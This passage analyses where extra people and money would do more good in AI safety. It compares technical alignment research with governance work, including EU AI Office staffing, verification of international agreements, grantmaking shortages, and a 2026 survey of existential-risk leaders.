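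Forty people are probably too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, four times the current number if all 40 now do this work. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, but the delay doesn't affect the office's powers over general-purpose models. EU enforcers will also have new work from December 2026, when bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images take effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

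The office has had trouble filling posts. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was still adding staff when enforcement began.

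An engineer who meets the requirements can fill a post if the office has vacancies. If the office lacks the budget for more posts, another applicant only adds to the competition, and an advocate who persuades the EU to pay for more staff would achieve more. People outside the office can help in either case. Segerie suggests working out what the office should demand from companies first, and checking whether the risk thresholds that companies publish make sense.

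### The United Nations and other governments

Segerie believes his small think tank was the first organisation to present the subject of loss of control at three major international institutions, which he doesn't name. Senior people often told him that others already covered an institution, but he then found that the coverage was a single talk one person had given there in 2023.

A single talk is not enough, because officials usually need to hear a message several times from people who don't work together. Segerie wants funders to stop rejecting governance projects for duplicating existing work. This complicates any search for tasks that nobody is doing, since a second group briefing the same ministry may be what persuades it, even if a second team designing the same insurance policy may waste its time.

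More people could meet diplomats regularly, brief new officials when staff change, and answer public consultations. Answering a consultation takes little effort, and so few submissions to the UN Global Dialogue mentioned loss of control that one more that did would stand out. Advocates could also agree on a shared request. Segerie's model is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to ask for the same ban and won a Nobel Peace Prize. More than 200 submissions to the Dialogue called for "red lines" on AI, so a similar coalition might be possible.

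The value of this work depends on how much these institutions can do. The Center for AI Policy focused on Congress because it thought only Congress could both overrule the largest companies and make lasting rules. If that is right, the lack of people at the UN may be a sensible choice. The UN would matter more if the United States and China agreed to limits in a treaty that other countries had to join. Work with a national government is easier to justify where the country could influence such a treaty, or where one person can achieve as much as ControlAI's employee did in Canada.

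### Verifying agreements and working with China

Countries are unlikely to accept limits on advanced AI unless they can check that others comply. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, lists verification technology and specialised third-party auditors among dozens of areas that need new projects. He says that funders haven't received good applications for many of the most important gaps. This is decent evidence that projects are scarce, though he doesn't estimate how many people already work on verification.

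Newcomers would have plenty to do. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit worked out how often inspectors would need to check AI chips to catch a forbidden training run. In 2025 Green-Lowe found no concrete estimates of how much the necessary chip features would cost or how soon manufacturers could provide them. He also wanted somebody to decide who would inspect the chips and how to punish violations. Hardware engineers would be more useful for the first two questions, and people with arms control experience for the other two.

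Segerie thinks basic verification methods are already good enough for a start, and that governments' lack of interest is the larger obstacle. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments will want an agreement and a 50% chance that a reliable method will be ready if they do. Raising the first chance by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the chance of a working agreement, while raising the second by one point adds only 0.1. But reliable methods may take years to develop, so it makes sense for a few specialists to begin now, even though persuading governments may deserve more people.

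An agreement would probably have to include China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on a deal between the United States and China by 2029. Someone who reads Chinese and knows China's AI industry could find out which limits Beijing might accept and which officials to approach.

There is less evidence that this work is short of people. The 2026 hiring review lists the Chinese AI industry among the critical areas of expertise in AI policy, and Muehlhauser cites China experts as an example of a role for which Coefficient usually wants several years of experience. Neither counts the people who already have this knowledge. McAleese's list has 15 FTEs at two Chinese governance bodies, but probably misses officials and academics. Either way, a beginner who speaks no Chinese and has no contacts would add little.

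### Choosing what to fund

The shortage of grantmakers delays a lot of spending. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in her first year. He said that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year. He was recruiting at the time, and Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so he and 80,000 Hours both had some interest in making the job attractive.

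One more grantmaker adds less than $30 million, because much of that money would still go out later. If a dollar does 20% less good when it arrives a year late, getting $30 million out a year sooner is worth the same as $6 million of new money. That is still a lot for one person. The value would be higher if a founder would otherwise have taken another job while waiting for the money, and lower if the extra projects were poor.

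The writer Scott Alexander doubted that a lack of staff was the real obstacle. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions with temporary grantmakers. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, and that others could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. New staff would also spend much of their time planning projects and finding people to run them. So Coefficient's standards partly cause the shortage. More staff would help most with governance projects that nobody has proposed yet.

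Green-Lowe wants funders to hire people with political experience, because he thinks former academics undervalue advocacy. His former colleague estimated that the major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. The governance grantmaker who spoke to the hiring reviewer doubted that political experience would help much, because advocates get so little feedback. Even so, a former Senate aide could probably judge better than an academic whether an applicant would do well in Congress. Hiring more grantmakers wouldn't remove the legal limits on funding lobbyists, so it would do more to expand governance research and new auditing groups than to expand advocacy.

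### Tasks that are empty for a good reason

Some governance tasks are unstaffed because nobody knows how to do them. For example, a law could require auditors to certify that a superintelligent system shares human values, but they would have no reliable test for this. Training more auditors wouldn't help, though technical alignment research might. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised or protected its model from theft, so a shortage of people for that work is a real staffing gap.

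Other tasks have no one working on them because the people who would have to act don't want the result. Green-Lowe suggested drafting visa rules that would bring more AI researchers to the United States, but acknowledged that the current administration is sceptical of immigration. Even a well-written draft may go unused until the government changes, unless it covers very few people. He also proposed a letter in which the government would promise not to bring antitrust cases against companies that agree on minimum safety standards. The companies apparently don't fear prosecution much, so the letter might only remove an excuse for not agreeing on standards.

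A task can be worth doing even if it meets opposition. Companies would probably resist giving away extraordinary profits, but in 2025 Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had asked one to adopt the clause. Writing a page of legal text and sending it to a few companies would take weeks, and their replies would show whether the idea needs a better draft, a campaign or a different government. Someone who plans to spend years on a task nobody is working on should first try a small version like this and speak to anyone who has attempted it.

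## Putting the steps together in a worked comparison

Suppose a donor can pay for one more person in either area and wants to know where that person would do more good. She assumes that the two areas are equally important and equally tractable, that both are past the set-up stage, and that returns are logarithmic. One more person then adds k/T to technical research, which has T people, and k/G to governance, which has G. Since k is the same in both, it cancels:

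value of one more person in governance / value of one more in technical research = T / G

A ratio above 1 favours governance, and a ratio below 1 favours technical research.

### How the ratio moves

The donor starts with the first version of McAleese's 2025 lists, which have 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs. The ratio is 1.27, so one more person would do 27% more good in governance.

She then notices that the governance list includes institutes that mostly study other subjects. If she counts only a quarter of the staff at six broad institutes, the governance count falls to 392 and the ratio rises to 1.58. If she also assumes, purely for illustration, that half of the technical work has no bearing on catastrophe, the technical count falls to 310 and the ratio to 0.79. One more person would then do about 26% more good in technical research than in governance.

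The table adds other choices she could defend and one she couldn't. The last column shows how much more tractable the less attractive area would have to be to match the other.

| What she counts | Technical | Governance | Ratio | Tractability gap that cancels the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on both lists | 620 | 489 | 1.27 | Technical research 1.27 times as tractable |
| Six broad policy bodies discounted | 620 | 392 | 1.58 | Technical research 1.58 times |
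| Broad bodies discounted, evaluators moved to governance | 520 | 492 | 1.06 | Technical research 1.06 times |
| Broad bodies discounted, 50% added for missing technical staff | 930 | 392 | 2.37 | Technical research 2.37 times |
| Broad bodies discounted, technical count halved | 310 | 392 | 0.79 | Governance 1.26 times |
| The same, with 80% relevance at the other policy bodies | 310 | 320 | 0.97 | Governance 1.03 times |
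| Strict relevance shares in both areas | 186 | 314 | 0.59 | Governance 1.69 times |
| Generous relevance shares in both areas | 484 | 445 | 1.09 | Technical research 1.09 times |
| All technical staff against 60 US advocates | 620 | 60 | 10.3 | Technical research 10.3 times |

The strict total includes 30% of technical work, and the generous total includes 78%. For governance, the strict total uses the low shares for the six broad bodies and 80% for the rest, while the generous total uses the high shares and counts the rest in full. Using McAleese's corrected lists would change little, giving 1.21 for the raw counts, 1.50 after discounting the broad bodies, and 0.75 after also halving the technical count.

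Except in the last row, a 2.4-fold difference in tractability would be enough to cancel any of these results, a gap far smaller than the 100-fold range Kwa considers plausible. Industry opposition and help from allies both change k for governance, so either could cancel these results even if the headcounts stayed the same.

The discounted rows also apply only to a recruit who would spend all her time on catastrophic risk. If recruits in both areas do the same mix of work as the existing staff, the discounts cancel and the original ratio of 1.27 is right. A donor who gives unrestricted money to an average organisation is closer to this second case than one who pays for a particular project on deceptive models.

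For a project that will take years, the donor should compare the work each area will have done by the end of it. Using the corrected totals and the growth of new organisations alone (20% a year in technical research, 43% in governance), technical staff would do about 4,900 person-years of work between 2025 and 2030 and governance staff about 7,000, a technical-to-governance ratio of 0.70. If every organisation has always been its present size, the growth rates are 16% and 18%, and the ratio is 1.14. So growth can also reverse the answer, even before any discount for relevance.

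### The comparison with 60 advocates

The ratio of 10, which appears to be the table's best argument for governance, compares technical researchers worldwide with advocates in one country. A fair comparison would use the same territory for both. Green-Lowe counted about 258 people working on AI governance in the United States, including researchers. If 60% of the 620 technical staff worked there, which is only a guess, they would number 372 and the ratio would be about 1.4.

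The ratio of about 10 (620/60) also compares all of technical research with a single task in governance, American advocacy. If the 60 advocates are among the 392 people in governance, they make up about 15% of that group. If advocacy also accounts for about 15% of the good that governance could do, the ratio becomes 620/60 × 60/392, or 1.58, the same as before. The figure of 10 is right only if American advocacy alone matters as much as all the technical research in the world.

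If advocacy accounted for half of what governance can achieve, the ratio would be about 5. That assumption may be true, but it is a claim about importance, and anyone who makes it should defend it as one.

### The input to check first

The relevance share of technical work deserves more checking than any other count or share because its strict and generous values differ by a factor of 2.6. The two governance totals differ by a factor of 1.4 and the two growth forecasts above by 1.6, while moving the evaluators changes the ratio by a factor of 1.5. Missing academics could double the technical count, but if the governance list misses people at a similar rate, much of that error cancels.

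The break-even point is also well inside the range. With 392 people in governance, the two areas break even when 63% of technical work is relevant. If relevance at the other policy bodies averages 80%, the break-even point falls to 52%. If every share between 30% and 78% is equally likely, governance has about a 31% chance of being the better choice in the first case and about a 55% chance in the second.

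The donor therefore only needs to find out whether the share is above or below the break-even point of 63%. The ten largest technical organisations employ about half the people on the list, so she could start by asking them. If their average share were 90%, the rest would have to average below 36% to bring the total under 63%. She could probably stop there and accept that governance has fewer relevant people.

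Tractability is even more uncertain, and it can't be measured by counting. One could ask experts in both areas what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues did for technical topics. The experts rated eight of those topics as highly important but not tractable with that much money and time, so the answers may depend a lot on the budget and the deadline. A survey that included governance would have to define progress in a way that covers both a new training method and a new law, which would be hard but seems worth trying.

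### What AI safety leaders said in 2026

The closest thing to an expert verdict on the comparison is a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in existential risk work. The organisers collected the answers in February 2026, before the event, and 59 respondents agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%.

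One of the two questions about resources asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. Answers ran from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards directing more resources to misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

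The −0.14 doesn't count against alignment research in particular, because a treaty limiting dangerous training runs would also reduce the risk of misaligned AI takeover.

The other question is more useful here. People could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields as "most important to direct significantly more resources to". Of the 58 who answered, more chose advocacy than anything else. Policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were also in the top group. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with only 15%, or about nine people, choosing it.

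Governance work appeared under at least four headings, which could have split its vote, but all four still did well. The format can't easily explain the low rank of technical research either, because anyone who thought it deserved much more money could have made it one of their three choices.

80,000 Hours says the result shows that advocacy is "the most under-resourced AI safety subfield relative to its importance". That is a reasonable interpretation, but the question didn't ask about importance and existing resources separately. A respondent might have chosen advocacy because few people do it, because it matters most, or because she thought it was about to get easier. One respondent chose sub-fields out of a wish to prepare for a serious but survivable AI crisis, so that it would lead to a good political response, which is a reason about k. By contrast, on the earlier question about risks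 and fields, another wrote that everything listed needed much more support, so the answers mainly reflected which options seemed most neglected.

This mixture makes the survey poor evidence about headcounts but fairly good evidence about marginal value, which is what the donor wants to know. If the respondents are right, k may well be higher for governance. Governance needs an advantage of only 1.26 to overcome the halved technical count, but the respondents didn't say how large they thought the advantage was. The survey would have been more informative if it had asked how many new technical researchers they would give up for one more advocate.

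Views on alignment may have affected the votes too. In memos written for the event, some attendees argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had already reduced many worrying signs in their models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. Someone in the first group might prefer to work on governance because alignment is going well enough without her, while someone in the second might prefer it because alignment is going too badly to rely on.

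### Criticism of the survey

The main objection is that the respondents were likely to agree with one another. A commenter wrote that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing the outlook of one cluster of effective altruist and AI safety groups, and had then given them memos by some of its most prominent members. He argued that presenting their answers as the view of the field's leaders would mostly amplify what that cluster already believed. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

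One of the organisers accepted that several popular memos and some of the talks had stressed AI-enabled takeover by humans, and that some people had read the memos before answering. But he thought many had probably completed the survey first. He also said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that the survey was partly a response to disagreements he had already heard about how to divide resources.

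The memos are a serious problem for the +0.78 given to AI-enabled takeover, since they promoted that agenda. They matter less for the low rank of technical research, although someone who had just read about authoritarian uses of AI might well have become more interested in political work.

Selection is a problem for both results, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Another commenter listed five groups outside the dominant cluster, including people who campaign for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people close to Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. More campaigners would probably have raised the vote for advocacy, and more academics might have raised it for technical research.

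The question about the current margin was also worded unclearly. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another, while others may have wanted the whole field to grow. This was less of a problem for the ranking of sub-fields, because respondents could choose at most three.

### Other surveys and funders' views

There seems to be no second survey in which one group of experts chose between technical research and catastrophic-risk governance. The nearest is the 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues of 111 American national-security practitioners, who saw the most significant gaps in the country's defences as institutional, such as slow responses, missing legal frameworks and poor coordination, rather than technical. This fits the Summit result and comes from people with very different careers, but it does not directly compare governance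 with alignment research, since a country that lacks a plan for an AI emergency can also lack a reliable way to align its models.

Career officials may also notice institutional failures more readily than technical ones. The survey's timing could have affected its results too. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the survey opened on 30 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos.

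Several individual judgements agree with the Summit result, including that of Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas and 77 organisations in 2025. Segerie cites the Summit survey in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* to support his claim that extra effort does more good through advocacy than through research. His comparison groups policy researchers with alignment researchers, so it doesn't support spending more on governance as a whole. One reader doubted his view that existing safety practices were good enough to start with, but still suspected that a fair number of researchers below the top tier should move towards advocacy.

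80,000 Hours also thinks advocacy is often neglected. It has heard that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find good candidates because advocacy has no established training programmes like those for researchers. But it warns that the job market is still small and that people without relevant experience may not find full-time work. For them, the low headcount may only reflect a lack of jobs.

Among funders, Jaan Tallinn is the clearest supporter of restrictions on AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists certifying data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. He also wants to fund some technical work, such as safety specifications and controls built into hardware. His Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give about $30 million in 2026, while Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, expected to give about $1 billion. Even if Tallinn's fund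 gave everything to governance, that would equal about 3% of Coefficient's expected giving.

Coefficient's staff are more concerned about the shortage of grantmakers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they closed one request for proposals to free staff time for planning new projects. That shortage limits spending on both governance and technical alignment research, so their concern doesn't show which is more neglected.

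The British government is the best example of a funder on the other side. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, and quoted Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, who called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The government presented the project as a way for safety to keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities, so it was not ranking alignment against governance. It also funds governance work, including at the same institute.

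The project's money could still change the donor's answer. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million, or roughly $35 million. That would pay for about 140 researchers for a year at $250,000 each. If they were all new to the field and did only relevant work, they would raise the halved technical count from 310 to 450 for that year. The ratio would rise from 0.79 to 1.15, and governance would again be the better choice.
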